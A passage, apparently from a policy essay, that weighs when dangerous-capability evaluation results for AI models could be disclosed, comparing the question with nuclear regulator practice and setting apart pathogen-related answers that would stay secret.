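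The NRC's practice of waiting until a plant has corrected a problem wouldn't work for these results either. Nobody can fix a model's knowledge of biology the way a plant repairs an alarm, and a developer that retrains a model can't recall leaked copies of the old weights, so results might stay secret forever. A regulator could instead review them on a fixed date, or when a freely downloadable model reached the same score. By then, old hacking transcripts would give attackers little that they couldn't produce themselves, and outside researchers could check how well the developer had run its tests. Answers that describe how to make a pathogen would have to stay secret, because they would be just as dangerous years later.
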